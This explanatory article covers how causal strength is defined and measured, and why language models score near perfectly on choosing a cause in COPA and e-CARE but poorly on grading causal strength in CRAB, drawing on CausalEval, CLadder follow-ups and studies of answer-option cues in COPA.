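# Why large language models pick out likely causes well but judge causal strength poorly

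## What is the difference between finding a cause and judging its strength?

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, as people do when they ask why a car will not start or whether a new tax hurt sales. Researchers now test it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Some tests, such as COPA and e-CARE, describe an everyday event and ask which of a few candidates is its most plausible cause or effect, a task called commonsense causal choice. CRAB, which draws on news reports, asks how strongly one event caused another. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of the field, lists choosing a cause and assessing its strength as separate tasks, and reports that models that choose very accurately on short texts do far worse on CRAB.

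### General and actual causation

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of general causation because it links kinds of events without mentioning a particular person, place or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) contrasts this with the claim that Jill's heavy smoking during the 2000s caused her to develop lung cancer. That is a claim of actual causation, about what happened in one case, and it implies that Jill smoked and developed lung cancer.

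A general causal claim can be true without holding in a particular case. Smoking causes lung cancer, but many smokers never develop it, and in one who does, the cause may be asbestos. Similarly, a fire investigator who knows that faulty wiring starts fires still has to find out whether it started a particular fire.

The obvious test for a cause, asking whether the effect would have happened without it, can miss real causes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, recount a case in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, Victoria drinks it, and Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison can act. Victoria would have died even if Sharon hadn't fired, so the test doesn't count the shooting as a cause. The usual fix is to run the test in a slightly altered situation, here one in which Paula never poisoned the tea. Definitions of causation then need rules about which alterations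 are allowed, because otherwise the poisoning would also count as a cause of death.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with a variable at each point and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable can end up causing itself.

Suppose smoking leaves tar in the lungs and the tar causes cancer. Tar is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. If smoking caused cancer only through tar, then among people with equal amounts of tar in their lungs, smokers would be no more likely than nonsmokers to get cancer. A researcher who compared only these people would wrongly conclude that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

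A confounder is a common cause of two variables. On hot days people buy more ice cream and swim more often, so ice cream sales and pool visits rise and fall together although neither affects the other. The link disappears among days that are equally hot.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. For example, lightning and arson can both start a forest fire. Over a whole year, the two are unrelated. Among days with a fire, though, they are linked, because if no lightning struck, an arsonist probably started the fire. Holding a collider fixed creates a link where none existed, so statisticians cannot simply hold every variable fixed.

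Halpern and Hitchcock use the same forest to show what a graph leaves out. L, M and F stand for lightning, the match and the fire, and each equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. In a dry forest either source is enough to start a fire, so F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, F = min(L, M). These formulas are called structural equations. Both forests have the same graph, but when lightning and the match are both present, removing the match prevents the fire only in the wet forest. An arrow in the graph shows that one variable affects another, but not how much.

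### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels according to the information needed to answer them. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) gives everyday examples of each.

Association is about which things occur together. For example, sales records alone can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention is about what happens when someone acts, such as when a shop doubles its price. Old sales records can't settle this, because earlier price rises took place in other market conditions and customers may react differently now. In symbols, P(y|x) is the probability of y among cases where x happens to be true, and P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when someone makes x true. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in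 a past case if something had been different, such as whether my headache would have stopped without the aspirin. Even an experiment can't answer this directly, because nobody can rerun the same headache without the aspirin.

Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a coin flip to distinguish them. A player who will receive $10,000 for calling the flip correctly calls heads and loses. Heads and tails were equally likely to win, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But on this flip tails would have won, so the counterfactual effect is $10,000.

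Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions on a higher one. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing helps. Knowledge of the mechanism, such as a causal graph, can help when combined with the data. Claims of actual causation, like the one about the wiring and the roof, are on the counterfactual level, where evidence is hardest to get.

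### What "causal strength" means

Causal strength is how much a cause contributes to its effect, expressed as a number or a grade. Sprenger (2017) observes in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* that philosophers have written a great deal about whether one thing causes another and much less about how strongly. Existing measures come from psychology, statistics, medicine and law, and they can give different numbers for the same facts.

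In a hypothetical trial, a coin toss decides who receives a treatment. 80% of the treated patients recover, compared with 60% of the untreated patients. How strong a cause of recovery is the treatment?

| Meaning of "strength" | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | recovery rate with the treatment minus the rate without | 0.2 |
| Causal power | that difference, divided by the share who do not recover untreated | 0.5 |
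| Average effect of an intervention | each patient's outcome if treated minus the outcome if not, averaged | 0.2 |
| Coefficient in a structural equation | change in the chance of recovery when treatment goes from 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of necessity | chance that a treated patient who recovered would not have done so untreated | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/(N + 1), where N counts the changes needed before the outcome hangs on the cause | varies by patient |

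A simple measure of causal strength is the difference P(e|c) − P(e|not c), where c is the cause and e is the effect. If c is a treatment and e is recovery, a difference of 0.2 means 20 extra recoveries for every 100 people treated.

The psychologist Patricia Cheng argued in *From Covariation to Causation* (1997) that the difference in recovery rates understates the strength of a cause like this one. Sixty of every 100 patients would have recovered anyway, so the treatment could help only the other 40, and it helped 20 of them. Cheng therefore divides the difference by 1 − P(e|not c), which gives 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The formula assumes that the treatment and all other causes of recovery act independently. A patient can then recover through the treatment (0.5) or through something else (0.6), and subtracting the overlap (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3) from their sum gives the observed 0.8.

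Dividing in this way also handles cases where the difference is uninformative. Cheng describes an allergy test in which a doctor scratched a patient's back and put a different food on each scratch. Every spot developed hives, but the patient was allergic to scratching, so the hives would have appeared without the food. The difference was zero for every food, yet the doctor could not conclude that the foods were harmless. Causal power is undefined in this case because the formula divides by zero, which fits the sensible conclusion that the test could not show whether the foods caused hives.

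Cheng treats judging whether something is a cause and estimating its strength as different goals. When other causes occur independently of the candidate, the difference between how often the effect occurs with and without the candidate never exceeds its causal power. That makes the difference a cautious guide to whether the candidate is a cause, but it can greatly underestimate the candidate's strength. A difference of 0.2 corresponds to a power of 0.2 if nobody recovers untreated, and to a power of 1 if 80% do.

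In Wang and colleagues' account, every patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and nobody ever sees both. The average effect is the average difference between the two. If a coin toss decides who is treated, a trial can estimate this effect from the difference in recovery rates between the two groups. But different individual effects can produce the same average. Recovery rates of 80% with treatment and 60% without could mean that the treatment saved 20 patients in every 100 and harmed none, or that it saved 40 and harmed 20 who would otherwise have recovered.

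That uncertainty matters when someone asks whether the treatment caused a particular patient's recovery. Between 20 and 40 of the 80 treated patients who recovered needed the treatment, so the probability of necessity is between 0.25 and 0.5. A larger trial of the same design would not narrow this range.

A coefficient in a structural equation measures how much the effect changes when the cause increases by one unit. The equation for the trial is chance of recovery = 0.6 + 0.2 × treatment. In linear equations, coefficients multiply along a chain. If a drug lowers a fever by two degrees, and each degree adds half a day in bed, the drug shortens the time in bed by one day. Coefficients also depend on the units, so a drug's coefficient is a thousand times larger per gram than per milligram.

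Degree of responsibility is a measure of actual causation. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define it as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, switching any one winning vote would change the result, so N is 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the trial, the treatment would have responsibility 1 for a patient's recovery if the recovery depended on the treatment alone. If a second drug, taken at the same moment, would have been enough by itself, the treatment's responsibility would be 1/2.

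Halpern's later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), warns that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it runs from 0 to 1. In the 11–0 election, each of the 11 voters has a degree of 1/6, so the degrees add up to 11/6 and can't be read as shares of 100%.

People also grade causes by how unusual they are. Suppose a neighbour doesn't water a homeowner's flowers while she is away in hot, dry weather, and they die. Either rain or watering would have saved them, yet some philosophers call the weather a cause but not the neighbour's neglect. Halpern and Hitchcock handle such cases by ranking situations by how normal they are, which lets one event be more of a cause than another. Two people can therefore agree on what happened, and on what would have happened had things been different, and still grade the causes differently.

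Researchers disagree about whether one measure of causal strength should be the default. Sprenger argues for the plain difference between the effect's probability with the cause and without it, partly because some rival measures ignore dilution, the addition of an unrelated event to the effect. Rain in New York raises umbrella sales there but has no bearing on whether FC Barcelona wins its next match, so it should be a weaker cause of "more umbrellas sold and Barcelona wins" than of "more umbrellas sold". The difference between the two probabilities shrinks accordingly, but their ratio stays the same. Cheng's measure for preventive causes is also unaffected by dilution. Sprenger restricts the argument to causal strength in the sense of making a difference, and the following case shows why. An assassin poisons the king's wine while a reliable second assassin waits to shoot the king if he does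 not drink. The king drinks and dies. The poison made almost no difference to his chance of dying, so the measure is near zero, though few people would call the poisoner a negligible cause of the death.

### When both figures mislead

The coin toss in the trial made the treated and untreated groups comparable. Suppose instead that patients choose whether to take the treatment, that those with mild cases are more likely to take it, and that the results are again 80% and 60%.

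| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 72 of 80 recover | 36 of 40 recover |
| Severe cases | 8 of 20 recover | 24 of 60 recover |
| All | 80 of 100 recover | 60 of 100 recover |

Mild cases recover 90% of the time and severe cases 40% of the time, with or without the treatment, so the treatment has no effect. The difference of 0.2 in recovery rates and the causal power of 0.5 come entirely from a confounder, the severity of the illness, which affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers. Cheng's formula requires other causes of recovery to be equally common with and without the treatment, which isn't the case here.

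Pearl corrects for this by computing the recovery rate within each severity group and weighting it by the group's share of all patients. Mild cases are 60% of patients, so the rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7 for both treated and untreated patients, and the effect is zero. The calculation works only if someone has measured severity and knows that it belongs in the graph. Assigning treatment by coin toss removes both requirements, because severity then no longer affects who gets treated.

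Confounding can even make a cause look protective. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, smokers live mostly in the country, and city air is more dangerous than tobacco. Smokers could then have less lung cancer than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk in both places. This kind of error interferes with identifying a cause as much as with judging its strength.

### An ordering and a scale

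Once confounding is ruled out, choosing the likelier cause requires less than judging how strong a cause is. If one option raises the probability of the effect and the other leaves it unchanged, then causal power (where it is defined) and the difference in probability are both above zero for the real cause and zero for the other option. A person or a model can therefore choose correctly without deciding what "strength" means.

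When two candidates are both real causes but have different baselines, their ranking can depend on how strength is measured. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) compares a cause that raises the chance of an effect from 0.8 to 0.9 with one that raises it from 0 to 0.2. The formula for causal power gives 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the first ranks higher. The probability of causation, a measure from epidemiology, divides the increase by the rate with the cause. It gives 0.11 and 1, which reverses the ranking. A rough ordering is enough to choose between causes only when their strengths are far enough apart.

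Judging a cause's strength also requires a scale, because two measures can rank causes identically and still give them different numbers. Sprenger calls such measures ordinally equivalent. The statistician I. J. Good proposed one that ranks generative causes exactly as Cheng's does, but it gives 0.69 for the treatment trial where Cheng's gives 0.5. Somebody grading a cause from 0 to 100 has to know which quantity the number represents and whether the cause is being compared with no treatment or with the drug doctors used before. For an event in the news, there are usually no recovery rates, so the grader must estimate what would have happened without the cause. Two readers may agree that a storm did more than bad wiring to cause a blackout, yet one may give the storm 60 and the other 90.

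## How large is the reported gap, and who reported it?

The best-known figures come from *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which gave fifteen language models questions from nine causal benchmarks, including COPA, e-CARE and CRAB. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered all of its COPA questions correctly but only a third of its CRAB questions. The study first appeared in October 2024, and a revision in February 2025 added reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All fifteen models are old by December 2026 standards.

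### How the study worked

Yu and colleagues sorted the nine benchmarks into three groups.

| Group | Benchmark | What a question asks | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery | COPA | Which of two events is the likelier cause or effect of an everyday event? | 2 |
| Causal discovery | e-CARE | The same kind of choice, on more varied subjects | 2 |
| Causal discovery | NPDS | Does one medical complaint cause another? | 2 |
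| Causal discovery | Corr2Cause | Does a causal claim follow from a list of correlations? | 3 |
| Causal inference | CLadder | Does one variable affect another, given a small causal graph and some probabilities? | 2 |
| Causal inference | CRAB | How strongly did one event in the news cause another? | 4 |
| Additional tasks | CRASS | What would have happened if an everyday event had gone differently? | 4 |
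| Additional tasks | MoCa | Did a particular event in a short story cause the outcome? | 2 |
| Additional tasks | TRAM | Which of two events is the likelier cause or effect? | 2 |

The researchers drew 500 random questions from each benchmark, or used the whole test set if it was smaller. They tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on 100 questions each because those models cost more to run.

Every prompt began by telling the model it was an expert in causal inference. One version then asked only for the answer, and the other asked the model to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). The researchers also ran both versions with worked examples before the question, two for most benchmarks and one for CRAB, whose texts are long. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in these examples, and the researchers checked it.

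A program then extracted the answer from each response. Responses in the wrong format counted as mistakes, so a low score can partly reflect correct answers that were marked wrong.

For comparison, three graduate students trained in causal reasoning each solved 100 random problems from most of the benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues averaged their scores. For e-CARE, CRASS and TRAM, Yu and colleagues used the human scores already published with those benchmarks. The students scored 98.7% on CRAB, which is surprisingly high for a judgment with four grades.

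### The scores

These are the accuracies, in per cent, without worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, step by step | Claude 3.5, direct | Claude 3.5, step by step | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 95.8 |
| e-CARE | 85 | 90 | 72 | 86 | 92.0 |
| NPDS | 56 | 73 | 63 | 71 | 97.7 |
| Corr2Cause | 47 | 49 | 45 | 35 | 94.5 |
| CLadder | 61 | 69 | 70 | 72 | 94.8 |
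| CRAB | 33 | 42 | 57 | 58 | 98.7 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 99.8% on COPA, 79.6% on e-CARE, 92.2% on CLadder and 32.2% on CRAB. On CLadder, OpenAI's o1 scored 89.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0%. These models nearly matched the students on CLadder, but o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o on CRAB.

COPA is the only benchmark on which models choose causes almost perfectly. On e-CARE, o3-mini missed about one question in five, and Claude 3.5, answering directly, missed more than one in four.

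The CRAB scores also vary widely, and not in the order the models' general ability would suggest. Yu and colleagues found that larger models did better overall, but on CRAB, Google's Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, scored 45.2% with a direct prompt, well ahead of GPT-4o and o3-mini. Claude 3.5 beat all three.

Some of the differences could be due to chance. A score of 33% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 43%. Random guessing gives 25% on CRAB, so GPT-4o's direct answers may have been no better than guesses. For o3-mini, which answered 500 questions, the range is about 28% to 36%, so it probably did slightly better than guessing.

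### What prompts and a Python tool changed

Asking for reasoning helped most on NPDS, where GPT-4o gained 17 points, and on e-CARE, where Claude 3.5 gained 14. On CRAB, GPT-4o gained 9 points and Claude 3.5 gained 1. On Corr2Cause, Claude 3.5 lost 10 points. Two mid-range scores on 100 questions each must differ by about 13 points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance, so only the gains on NPDS and e-CARE are reasonably clear.

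Worked examples had similarly uneven effects. Two examples raised Claude 3.5's direct score on CLadder from 70% to 83%. The single example on CRAB raised GPT-4o's direct score from 33% to 37% and lowered Claude 3.5's from 57% to 56%. On average across models, a prompt with both examples and written reasoning worked best, but the causal inference group still scored lower than the other two.

Yu and colleagues also tried a more structured prompt called CausalCoT, which divides a CLadder problem into six steps. The model writes down the causal graph, names the type of question, puts the question into symbols, collects the given probabilities, derives a formula and calculates the result.

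Another variant let a model write and run Python code. The printed example shows why that may not be enough. In a made-up world, smoking affects both how hard people work and whether they have freckles, and hard work also affects freckles. The question is whether smoking would make freckles less likely if its effect through hard work were ignored. The given probabilities of freckles are:

| | Nonsmokers | Smokers |
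|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 92% | 80% |
| Hard-working | 50% | 36% |

Among people who work equally hard, smokers have freckles less often, so the answer is yes. The model's code instead computed the overall freckle rate for each group, 84.86% for nonsmokers and 47.44% for smokers. The arithmetic was correct, but the formula was wrong because smokers in this world are much more likely to work hard, so the overall rates include the effect that the question excludes. The model then noted that smoking appeared to reduce freckles, but answered "No".

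### What kinds of mistakes the models made

To see why models failed, Yu and colleagues read 100 wrong answers from each benchmark, taken from GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They sorted the mistakes into four types.

Logical errors were the most common. This broad category covers reversed cause and effect, self-contradiction and sweeping conclusions from single cases. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a car needs one special battery to start and has two, one from Billy and one from Suzy. A model concluded that Billy caused the car to start. They marked this wrong because Suzy's battery would have been enough without his.

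That verdict relies on the same simple test that failed in the poisoned tea case. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, Billy is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1/2, so some of the "logical errors" may be disagreements about what counts as a cause.

The statistical errors are easier to accept. One model concluded that exercise helps from a study in which 70% of people who exercised recovered, compared with 60% of those who didn't. But the people who exercised were 20 years younger on average, so age was a likely confounder.

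In probabilistic errors, the model mishandles numbers. One question, written in nonsense words, asked whether "kwox" is less likely when "yupt" is present. The model should have compared the chance of kwox with and without yupt, but it compared a single figure with 50%. It also added incorrectly, reporting 0.514 for a sum that comes to 0.547, and then treated 0.514 as smaller than 0.5.

In contextual errors, a model overlooks part of the situation. One model was told that everyone who left a company in the last quarter had first finished a major project, and it concluded that finishing projects makes people leave. The text listed other reasons for leaving, such as relocation, and did not include how many of the people who stayed had also finished projects.

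### Correcting for guessing

Raw accuracy exaggerates performance on tests with few options, because a model that knows nothing still gets half the answers right on COPA and a quarter on CRAB. Chance-corrected accuracy removes this advantage:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the formula. A score of 0 means pure guessing, and a score of 1 means every answer is correct. Accuracies of 75% on COPA and 62.5% on CRAB both become 0.5.

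| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, step by step | Claude 3.5, direct | Claude 3.5, step by step | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| e-CARE | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| NPDS | 1/2 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Corr2Cause | 1/3 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| CLadder | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
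| CRAB | 1/4 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

The corrected scores for o3-mini are 1.00 on COPA, 0.59 on e-CARE, 0.84 on CLadder and 0.10 on CRAB.

The gap between COPA and CRAB remains after the correction, so the number of options does not explain it. The corrected gap is about 0.9 for GPT-4o with direct prompts and for o3-mini, and a little over 0.5 for Claude 3.5.

The gap between e-CARE and CRAB is less robust. With direct prompts, Claude 3.5 scored 72% on e-CARE and 57% on CRAB, but the scores are 0.44 and 0.43 after correction for chance. With step-by-step prompts, the gap reappears because performance improved on e-CARE but not on CRAB.

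CRAB also no longer looks unusually hard. GPT-4o's direct answers were about as close to guessing on NPDS as on CRAB, and Claude 3.5 did much worse on Corr2Cause than on CRAB with either prompt.

The correction assumes that a model that can't work out the answer picks each option equally often. Real models favour particular answers, which can push the corrected score below zero. Claude 3.5's direct score on MoCa was 42%, which corrects to −0.16.

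### Does "discovery" beat "inference"?

Yu and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with causal inference and do better on causal discovery. They cite GPT-4o's scores of 100% on COPA and 61% on CLadder. GPT-4o's corrected direct scores support this conclusion, averaging 0.51 on the four discovery benchmarks and 0.16 on the two inference benchmarks. Claude 3.5's averages barely differ, at 0.46 and 0.41.

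Even GPT-4o's advantage comes entirely from COPA and e-CARE. Without them, its discovery average falls to 0.16, level with its inference average. Claude 3.5's falls to 0.22, about half its inference average. Scores also vary widely within the inference group, where o3-mini scored 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.10 on the other.

The label "discovery" is part of the problem. In statistics, causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which, and COPA contains no data. In a typical COPA question, a man has a hoarse voice and the model must choose whether he had a cold or had quit smoking. In an e-CARE question, someone wants to go to space and the model must choose whether they hoped to become an astronaut or a calligrapher. NPDS prompts contain no patient records, only claims to mark true or false, such as that pain in the left Achilles tendon causes chest trouble on the right,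 with the complaints named in Swedish. Of the four, only Corr2Cause supplies statistical facts to reason from.

Yu and colleagues cite earlier results showing that a language model can name the right causal direction without discovering it in data. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs test whether a method can tell which of two variables causes the other. Statistical methods that analysed measurements of the variables scored between 0.68 and 0.83, while GPT-4, drawing on its understanding of language, scored 0.96.

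Pearl's three levels don't separate the high scores from the low ones any better. The questions in CRASS are counterfactual, which puts them at the highest level, such as what would have happened if a woman had not opened a treasure chest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered at least 95% of them correctly.

It is better to divide the benchmarks by whether general knowledge of everyday life is enough to answer the questions. It is enough on COPA, CRASS and TRAM, and mostly on e-CARE, and the models did best on these four. The other benchmarks depend on more specific information: medical vocabulary, a list of correlations, a set of probabilities, a news report or the details of a story. The reasoning models did well on one of these, CLadder, where a calculation gives the answer. CRAB has no formula to apply, and o3-mini, the only reasoning model with a clear record there, scored barely above chance.

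This division is still tentative because the benchmarks differ in text length, number of options, subject and how people produced the correct answers. Comparing average scores can't show which of these differences matters.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Zhao and colleagues repeated the finding in their September 2026 survey, but they relied on the CausalEval scores and did not measure the gap again. The newest model behind those scores was by then more than a year and a half old. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models struggle on CRAB because its texts are long and its events can have several causes of different strengths. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Yu and colleagues did not vary text length or the number of causes separately.

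No scores for 2026 models on COPA, e-CARE, Corr2Cause or CRAB seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

Researchers have kept testing models on CLadder, however, partly because the original reasoning-model scores came from small samples. Vamosi and Forkert (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, pointed out that its questions vary widely in difficulty, so an average over 100 of them depends on which ones the sample includes. They ran two open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions. Qwen3-32B scored 84.16%, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 78.03%. On the counterfactual questions alone, they scored 71.53% and 67.94%.

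In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's software to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-4o scored 70.6% on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 81.4% when it answered immediately and 94.7% when it reasoned first, matching the graduate students' score in CausalEval. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that some other recent models still mistook questions about interventions for questions about association, at rates from 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47.6% for GPT-5.4-nano.

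High scores on CLadder may not show causal reasoning, however. Clarke and colleagues found that the software that generates the questions leaves patterns in them. A model can answer many questions about the effect of an intervention by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as question length and the presence of certain words, and it scored 87%.

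Clarke and colleagues then deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from CLadder's questions. Five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when the probabilities were missing, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a similar test from a different research team, GPT-5.5 and other models in its family scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

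Their results give some evidence against that as a full explanation. GPT-5.5 gained 13 points by reasoning before it answered, although its training data was the same in both conditions. The questions about colliders are the easiest to answer by pattern, because the wording alone determines the correct answer, and the random forest got all of them right. A model that had thoroughly absorbed CLadder's patterns should have found them trivial, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, got only 69.7% of them right even with reasoning.

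## Why do models score so high on COPA and e-CARE?

A model could do well on COPA and e-CARE without knowing much about causes. Right answers might share vocabulary with the question, wrong answers might contain giveaways, and the questions might be in the model's training data. Researchers have tested these possibilities, mostly on models released before 2025.

### How researchers built the two benchmarks

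COPA dates from 2011. Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* gives roughly this example: A man broke his toe. Was the cause that he got a hole in his sock, or that he dropped a hammer on his foot?

Researchers wrote COPA's 1,000 questions by hand and had two people answer each one. The two disagreed on 26 questions, which the team replaced with questions on which both agreed (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012, *SemEval-2012 Task 7*). People score about 99% on COPA partly because its makers removed these borderline cases and kept only questions whose two candidate answers differ widely in causal strength.

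However, Gordon and colleagues call both options conceivable. The question writers deliberately made the wrong one close in meaning to the premise, to hamper programs that only match related words.

e-CARE is newer and about twenty times larger, with 21,324 questions. Du, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *e-CARE*, began with general statements such as "Copper is a good thermal conductor" and asked annotators to write a cause and an effect that the statement would explain. One annotator wrote that Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it over a fire, and that his fingers immediately feel burnt. The same annotator then wrote a wrong option, that the block stays the same.

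Du and colleagues checked 200 of the e-CARE questions with new raters, who could also answer "none of the above". The raters agreed with the official answer 92% of the time, so a model that scores 86% is only 6 points below human performance. Models do worse on e-CARE than on COPA partly because e-CARE requires more specialised knowledge, for example of biology.

### Word association

The first programs to attempt COPA counted words. They relied on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

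PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Suppose "hammer" and "toe" each appear in one passage in 1,000. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in about one passage in a million. If they actually appear together in 20 per million, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is about 4.3. To answer a COPA question, a program compares the words of the premise with the words of each option and picks the option with the stronger association.

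This method scored 58.8% when the counts came from old books and 65.4% when they came from 10.4 million personal stories on blogs. Random guessing would score 50%. Gordon and colleagues found these results discouraging and doubted that statistics from large collections of text could ever bring a program near human performance.

PMI counts words that appear together for any reason, not just a causal one. In another COPA question, someone knocks on a neighbour's door, and the neighbour either invites them in or leaves the house. "Knock" goes with "invite", but "door" also goes with "house", which favours the wrong answer. In *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts* (2016), Luo, Sha and colleagues therefore counted only words that people had linked causally. They searched 1.6 billion web pages for 53 phrases such as "led to", "because" and "caused by", and paired every content word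 on the cause side with every content word on the effect side. A sentence about a storm that caused damage on the landing beaches yields storm → damage, but also storm → beach. The search produced 62.7 million distinct pairs, enough for the useful ones to stand out from the noise.

From these pairs, Luo and colleagues calculated what they called causal strength. In the formulas, p(c) is the share of pairs with word c as the cause, p(e) is the share with word e as the effect, and p(c, e) is the share that link the two:

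necessity = p(c, e) / (p(c)^0.66 × p(e))

sufficiency = p(c, e) / (p(c) × p(e)^0.66)

causal strength = necessity^λ × sufficiency^(1 − λ)

Necessity is high if people who write about the effect usually name this cause, and sufficiency is high if people who write about the cause usually name this effect. The exponent 0.66 adjusts for how common words are, and λ sets the relative weight of necessity and sufficiency.

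In one COPA question, someone tips a bottle, and the liquid in it either pours out or freezes. Both options contain "liquid" and "bottle", so the answer depends on "pour" and "freeze". In a hypothetical collection of one million cause-effect pairs, "tip" is the cause in 1,000, "pour" is the effect in 2,000 and "freeze" is the effect in 1,000.

| | tip → pour | tip → freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the collection | 40 | 2 |
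| Share of the effect's causes that are "tip" | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Necessity | 1.91 | 0.19 |
| Share of the effects of "tip" that are this word | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Sufficiency | 2.42 | 0.19 |
| Causal strength with λ = 0.5 | 2.15 | 0.19 |

The program does the same for "bottle" and the other word pairs, adds up the results for each option, and divides each total by the number of words. Here the option with "pour" scores much higher.

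With this method, Luo and colleagues answered 70.2% of COPA questions correctly in 2016, compared with at most 61.6% for PMI on the same web text. Guessing would get 50%, so word statistics alone could account for about 40% of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

Luo and colleagues' score reached 70.2% on COPA with λ at both 0.9 and 1.0. At 1.0 the sufficiency part drops out, and the score measures only how typical one word is among the reported causes of another. It does not estimate what would have happened without the cause, and it is not causal strength in any sense that philosophers or statisticians use.

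In an experiment with e-CARE, Du and colleagues used a version of the score to grade explanations, assuming that a good explanation would raise the strength between a cause and its effect. Human explanations raised it by 0.144, and those from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, raised it by 0.105. But volunteers accepted 89.5% of the human explanations and only 20% of GPT-2's. The score rose with related words whether or not they explained anything.

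### Cues in the answer options

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary signals from his handler. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), Kavumba and colleagues looked for similar signals in COPA. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that learn the task from COPA's 500 training questions before answering its 500 test questions.

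The wording of the options does hint at the answer. In 106 of the training questions, the word "a" appears in only one option, and that option is correct 57.5% of the time. When only one option contains "the", that option is correct just 38.8% of the time. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the options without the premise, and it scored 59.6%, where guessing would score about 50%.

The model without premises had answered 190 of the 500 test questions correctly in all three training runs. BERT scored 83.9% on these easy questions and 71.9% on the 310 hard ones, so it probably relied on the cues.

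They removed the cues by writing a mirror image of each training question. In an original question, a stain came out of a shirt, and the options are that the owner bleached it or patched it. In the mirrored question, the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching becomes the right answer. Every option is correct once and wrong once, so its wording alone doesn't reveal whether it is the right answer. The original and mirrored questions together are called Balanced COPA. The mirrored questions were slightly harder for people, who scored 97% on a sample of Balanced COPA and 100% on a sample of the original.

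The test questions stayed the same. These are the scores, in per cent, after each kind of training:

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | Balanced | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa | Original | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

After training on Balanced COPA, BERT no longer did better on the easy questions than on the hard ones, but its overall score hardly changed. RoBERTa's score rose slightly, but Balanced COPA has twice as many questions as the original. When the number of training questions was held at 500, RoBERTa scored 86.1%.

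RoBERTa's original gap of 6.3 points between easy and hard questions is also weak evidence that it used cues. An earlier word-association method that never trained on COPA had the same gap (75.3% against 69.0%), so the easy questions may be easier for reasons other than cues.

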